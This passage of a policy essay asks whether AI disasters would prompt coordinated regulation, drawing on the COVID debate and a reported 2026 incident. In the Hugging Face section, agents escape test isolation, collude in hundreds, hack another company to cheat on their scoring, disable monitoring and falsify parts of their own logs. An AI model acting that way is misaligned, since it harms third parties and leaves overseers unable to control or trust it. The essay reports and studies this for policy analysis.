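| Response available | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Partly |

Past cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life makes more of an impression than technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, an advanced attack that few people outside the security profession remember. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol and bought more than they needed. The blackout considered here would be far worse than either attack.

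The condition about blame can be met without attribution. Everyone might agree that an AI system had attacked the grids while governments still disagreed about whose it was. Public anger would then probably fall on the suspected country. The blackout could meet this condition, fail to meet the next one, and start the dispute that breaks coordination.

Backlash is the most doubtful of the eight. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US government sensibly ordered pipeline companies to report attacks and strengthen their defences. The equivalent after an AI attack would be money for AI defences, and companies can already cite defensive acceleration as a reason to build more capable models in response. Voters might lose patience if attacks continued and the defences kept failing, but several more disasters could happen first.

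If a warning had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would have a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all. At 90 per cent each, the chance would be 43 per cent. These figures are too low, because the conditions tend to occur together (a sudden disaster is usually a surprise too) and some are not strictly necessary. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had felt much harm from ozone loss. The sceptics also count a response as successful only if it is strong enough to stop the development of superintelligence. A treaty that only let inspectors into laboratories would not meet that standard, but it could still reduce the number of uncontrolled AI projects.

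### The argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made a simpler case for pessimism in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had told colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. By his account, the attempts since then had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous in order to study them) after a pandemic had killed tens of millions, they would not manage the harder job of restraining AI.

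He considered the pandemic a much easier case. Governments often fund the laboratories concerned, so they could simply stop, and the main opposition was a handful of researchers who found the work exciting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

Soares took seriously the objection that his allies were young and little known in 2021 and that senior advisers might do better after a later disaster, but he doubted that good advisers change much. One reader countered with cases in which governments had acted firmly on a threat: the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Another reader, in Britain, had found pandemic policy surprisingly easy to influence.

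Most of the cases on that list are not warning shots. Governments dealt with Y2K before anything went wrong, and they began tracking asteroids without a disaster to prompt them. The September 11 attacks were a shock, but they led to some measures, such as secret surveillance, and similar measures would make AI projects harder to check. The list shows that governments can act, which Soares didn't deny. A reader who defended him replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

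COVID-19 is also a partly unfair test, because nobody could prove that the virus came from a laboratory, so officials had no agreed reason to restrict laboratory work. Soares could answer that the pandemic showed what an escaped virus might do, even if this one did not escape from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a pause on such funding in the United States until officials had written new rules. But the order came over five years after the outbreak, covered only federal funding and fell far short of the global ban that Soares had in mind. A comparable delay after an AI disaster might be longer than the time left to act.

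### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The report was written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

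OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they had identified it as outside their assigned tasks. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test, so that the agents could cheat on it.

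The damage was small. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the agents reached some internal datasets and login credentials, and Hugging Face revoked the credentials and fixed the flaws. OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had escaped until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July.

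The incident was unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI, the developer, admitted responsibility and let outsiders investigate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the data did not cover everything the agents had done. There was also so much data that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of their own record. Investigators of a larger disaster therefore could not assume that the logs were accurate, even if the company had kept them honestly.

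In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra called the incident a major warning shot. She doubted that there would be another as clear, because later agents might hide their tracks better and companies might cover up what they found. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found hundreds working together, some of them risking failure at their own tasks to help the group. She felt that this was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to AI taking control of the company that built it and then seizing power more widely. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

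There is no scale for measuring "halfway", and readers asked Cotra how such a takeover would happen. One also asked why OpenAI hadn't just disconnected the test machines from the internet. If carelessness was the main problem, the remedy is better-sealed test environments. CNAS drew the wider conclusion that AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, a problem that sealed test environments do little to address. Both readings are reasonable, so people can disagree about what an incident was a warning of even when they know its cause.

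### What officials did next

The American states responded most quickly. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 attorneys general wrote to its chief executive (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They blamed the company for the break-in, told it to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They could not compel OpenAI to do this by letter, but they raised the prospect of penalties if evidence disappeared. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

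The request to stop testing shows how a warning can prompt a counterproductive response. Developers run hacking tests partly to learn how dangerous a model is. A company that stopped running them would remove one source of accidents, but both it and the government would know less about what its models could do.

California went further on 16 November by suing OpenAI over the incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company's practices endanger the public and make it a "public nuisance" under state law, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state they had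 lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents they knew about. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The company doesn't have to change its practices unless it loses or settles.

If California wins, a court could impose duties that OpenAI has so far accepted only voluntarily. But the case may also lead other companies to disclose less, because Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring. Wijk and colleagues similarly acknowledge having worried that their investigation could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. A law requiring every company to report such incidents would reduce this problem, because companies could then be penalized for staying silent too.

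Congress was already working on AI before July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft published on 4 June, and a House member introduced a separate incident-reporting bill on 25 June. The FRONTIER Act appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its sponsors had drawn it from a broader bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The act would have required audits and incident reports from the largest developers, under national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

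Attention grew over the autumn but did not produce a law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in mid-September that a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing for a vote on their joint bill. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

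*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by 4 December there were three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, grew out of an outline that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have suspended state laws for three years. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

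The break-in may have contributed to that shift, but in the same months cyberattacks by people using AI agents increased, the country held midterm elections, and OpenAI disclosed more incidents, including the Medicare breach. These events happened too close together to separate their effects by timing.

In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission could use an existing law, the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports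 that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. An investigation could strengthen outside checks on American developers but could also annoy the American government.

The talks between the United States and China matter most for an AI race. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The tensions between the two countries over AI were much wider than one break-in at an American company, but the channel could still help keep a disputed incident from becoming a crisis.

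Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should be kept "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements, and without a text neither government can show that the other has broken its commitments.

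| Response | Linked to the break-in? | Binding? | Effect on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general, August | Yes, explicitly | The letter is not; Alabama's subpoena is | Slightly stronger oversight |
| California's lawsuit, November | Yes, explicitly | Only if a court rules or OpenAI settles | Could strengthen oversight or discourage disclosure |
| Bills in Congress | Unclear, since drafting began earlier | No, none is law | Could greatly strengthen oversight in the United States |
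| Reported EU investigations | Yes, along with Anthropic's incidents | The law is, but lawyers dispute its reach | Could strengthen oversight, with some friction |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September | No clear link | No | Modestly stronger |
| Shenzhen talks, November | No clear link | No | Slightly stronger, if the promises last |

Most of the effects are positive, but almost none are secure. The responses that officials tied most firmly to the break-in are domestic or European, and those involving China have the weakest connection to it. Nothing in the table limits the capability of the AI systems that companies or governments may build.

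The response has also been discouragingly slow. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties within five months. Four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had three proposals but had passed no law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Cotra was right in August about what agents would be able to do in six months, those measures would come more than a year too late.

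### Why small incidents predict little

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably too small to be much help in forecasting the aftermath of a real catastrophe. It killed nobody, fell far short of what even California's law counts as catastrophic, and had effects that few people outside the industry noticed in their lives. It met some of the sceptics' conditions, because it was sudden, surprised even its investigators and was undeniably the work of AI, but it was hardly visceral, which they also require. A blackout that stopped hospitals might therefore produce a much stronger demand for limits on AI than this incident did.

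The blackout might also produce a much worse quarrel. In this case, both the developer and the victim were American companies, so no government had reason to suspect a foreign attack. The developer confessed within two weeks. Nobody had to decide whether to retaliate before the evidence was available, and officials had time to write letters and draft bills because they had no emergency to manage. Clear attribution, one of five conditions that seem to have helped states cooperate after past disasters, was present here but would probably be missing after the blackout. The American and Chinese governments kept talking in autumn 2026, but neither was accusing the other of causing mass deaths.

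The responses seen in 2026 are only weak evidence of whether an AI catastrophe would strengthen or weaken coordination, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one theory holds that it would strengthen coordination and another that it would weaken it. Both allow for some cautious talks and unfinished bills after a minor incident. If the 2026 responses had an 80 per cent chance of occurring under the first theory and a 70 per cent chance under the second, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of 53 per cent.

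Small incidents can also change how people respond to a large one. They give officials practice, and channels for reporting incidents and draft bills may be ready when needed. But they can also make the public less attentive. By the time of a catastrophe, voters might have read about so many escaped AI agents that another one would not surprise them, at least until they learned how much damage it had done.
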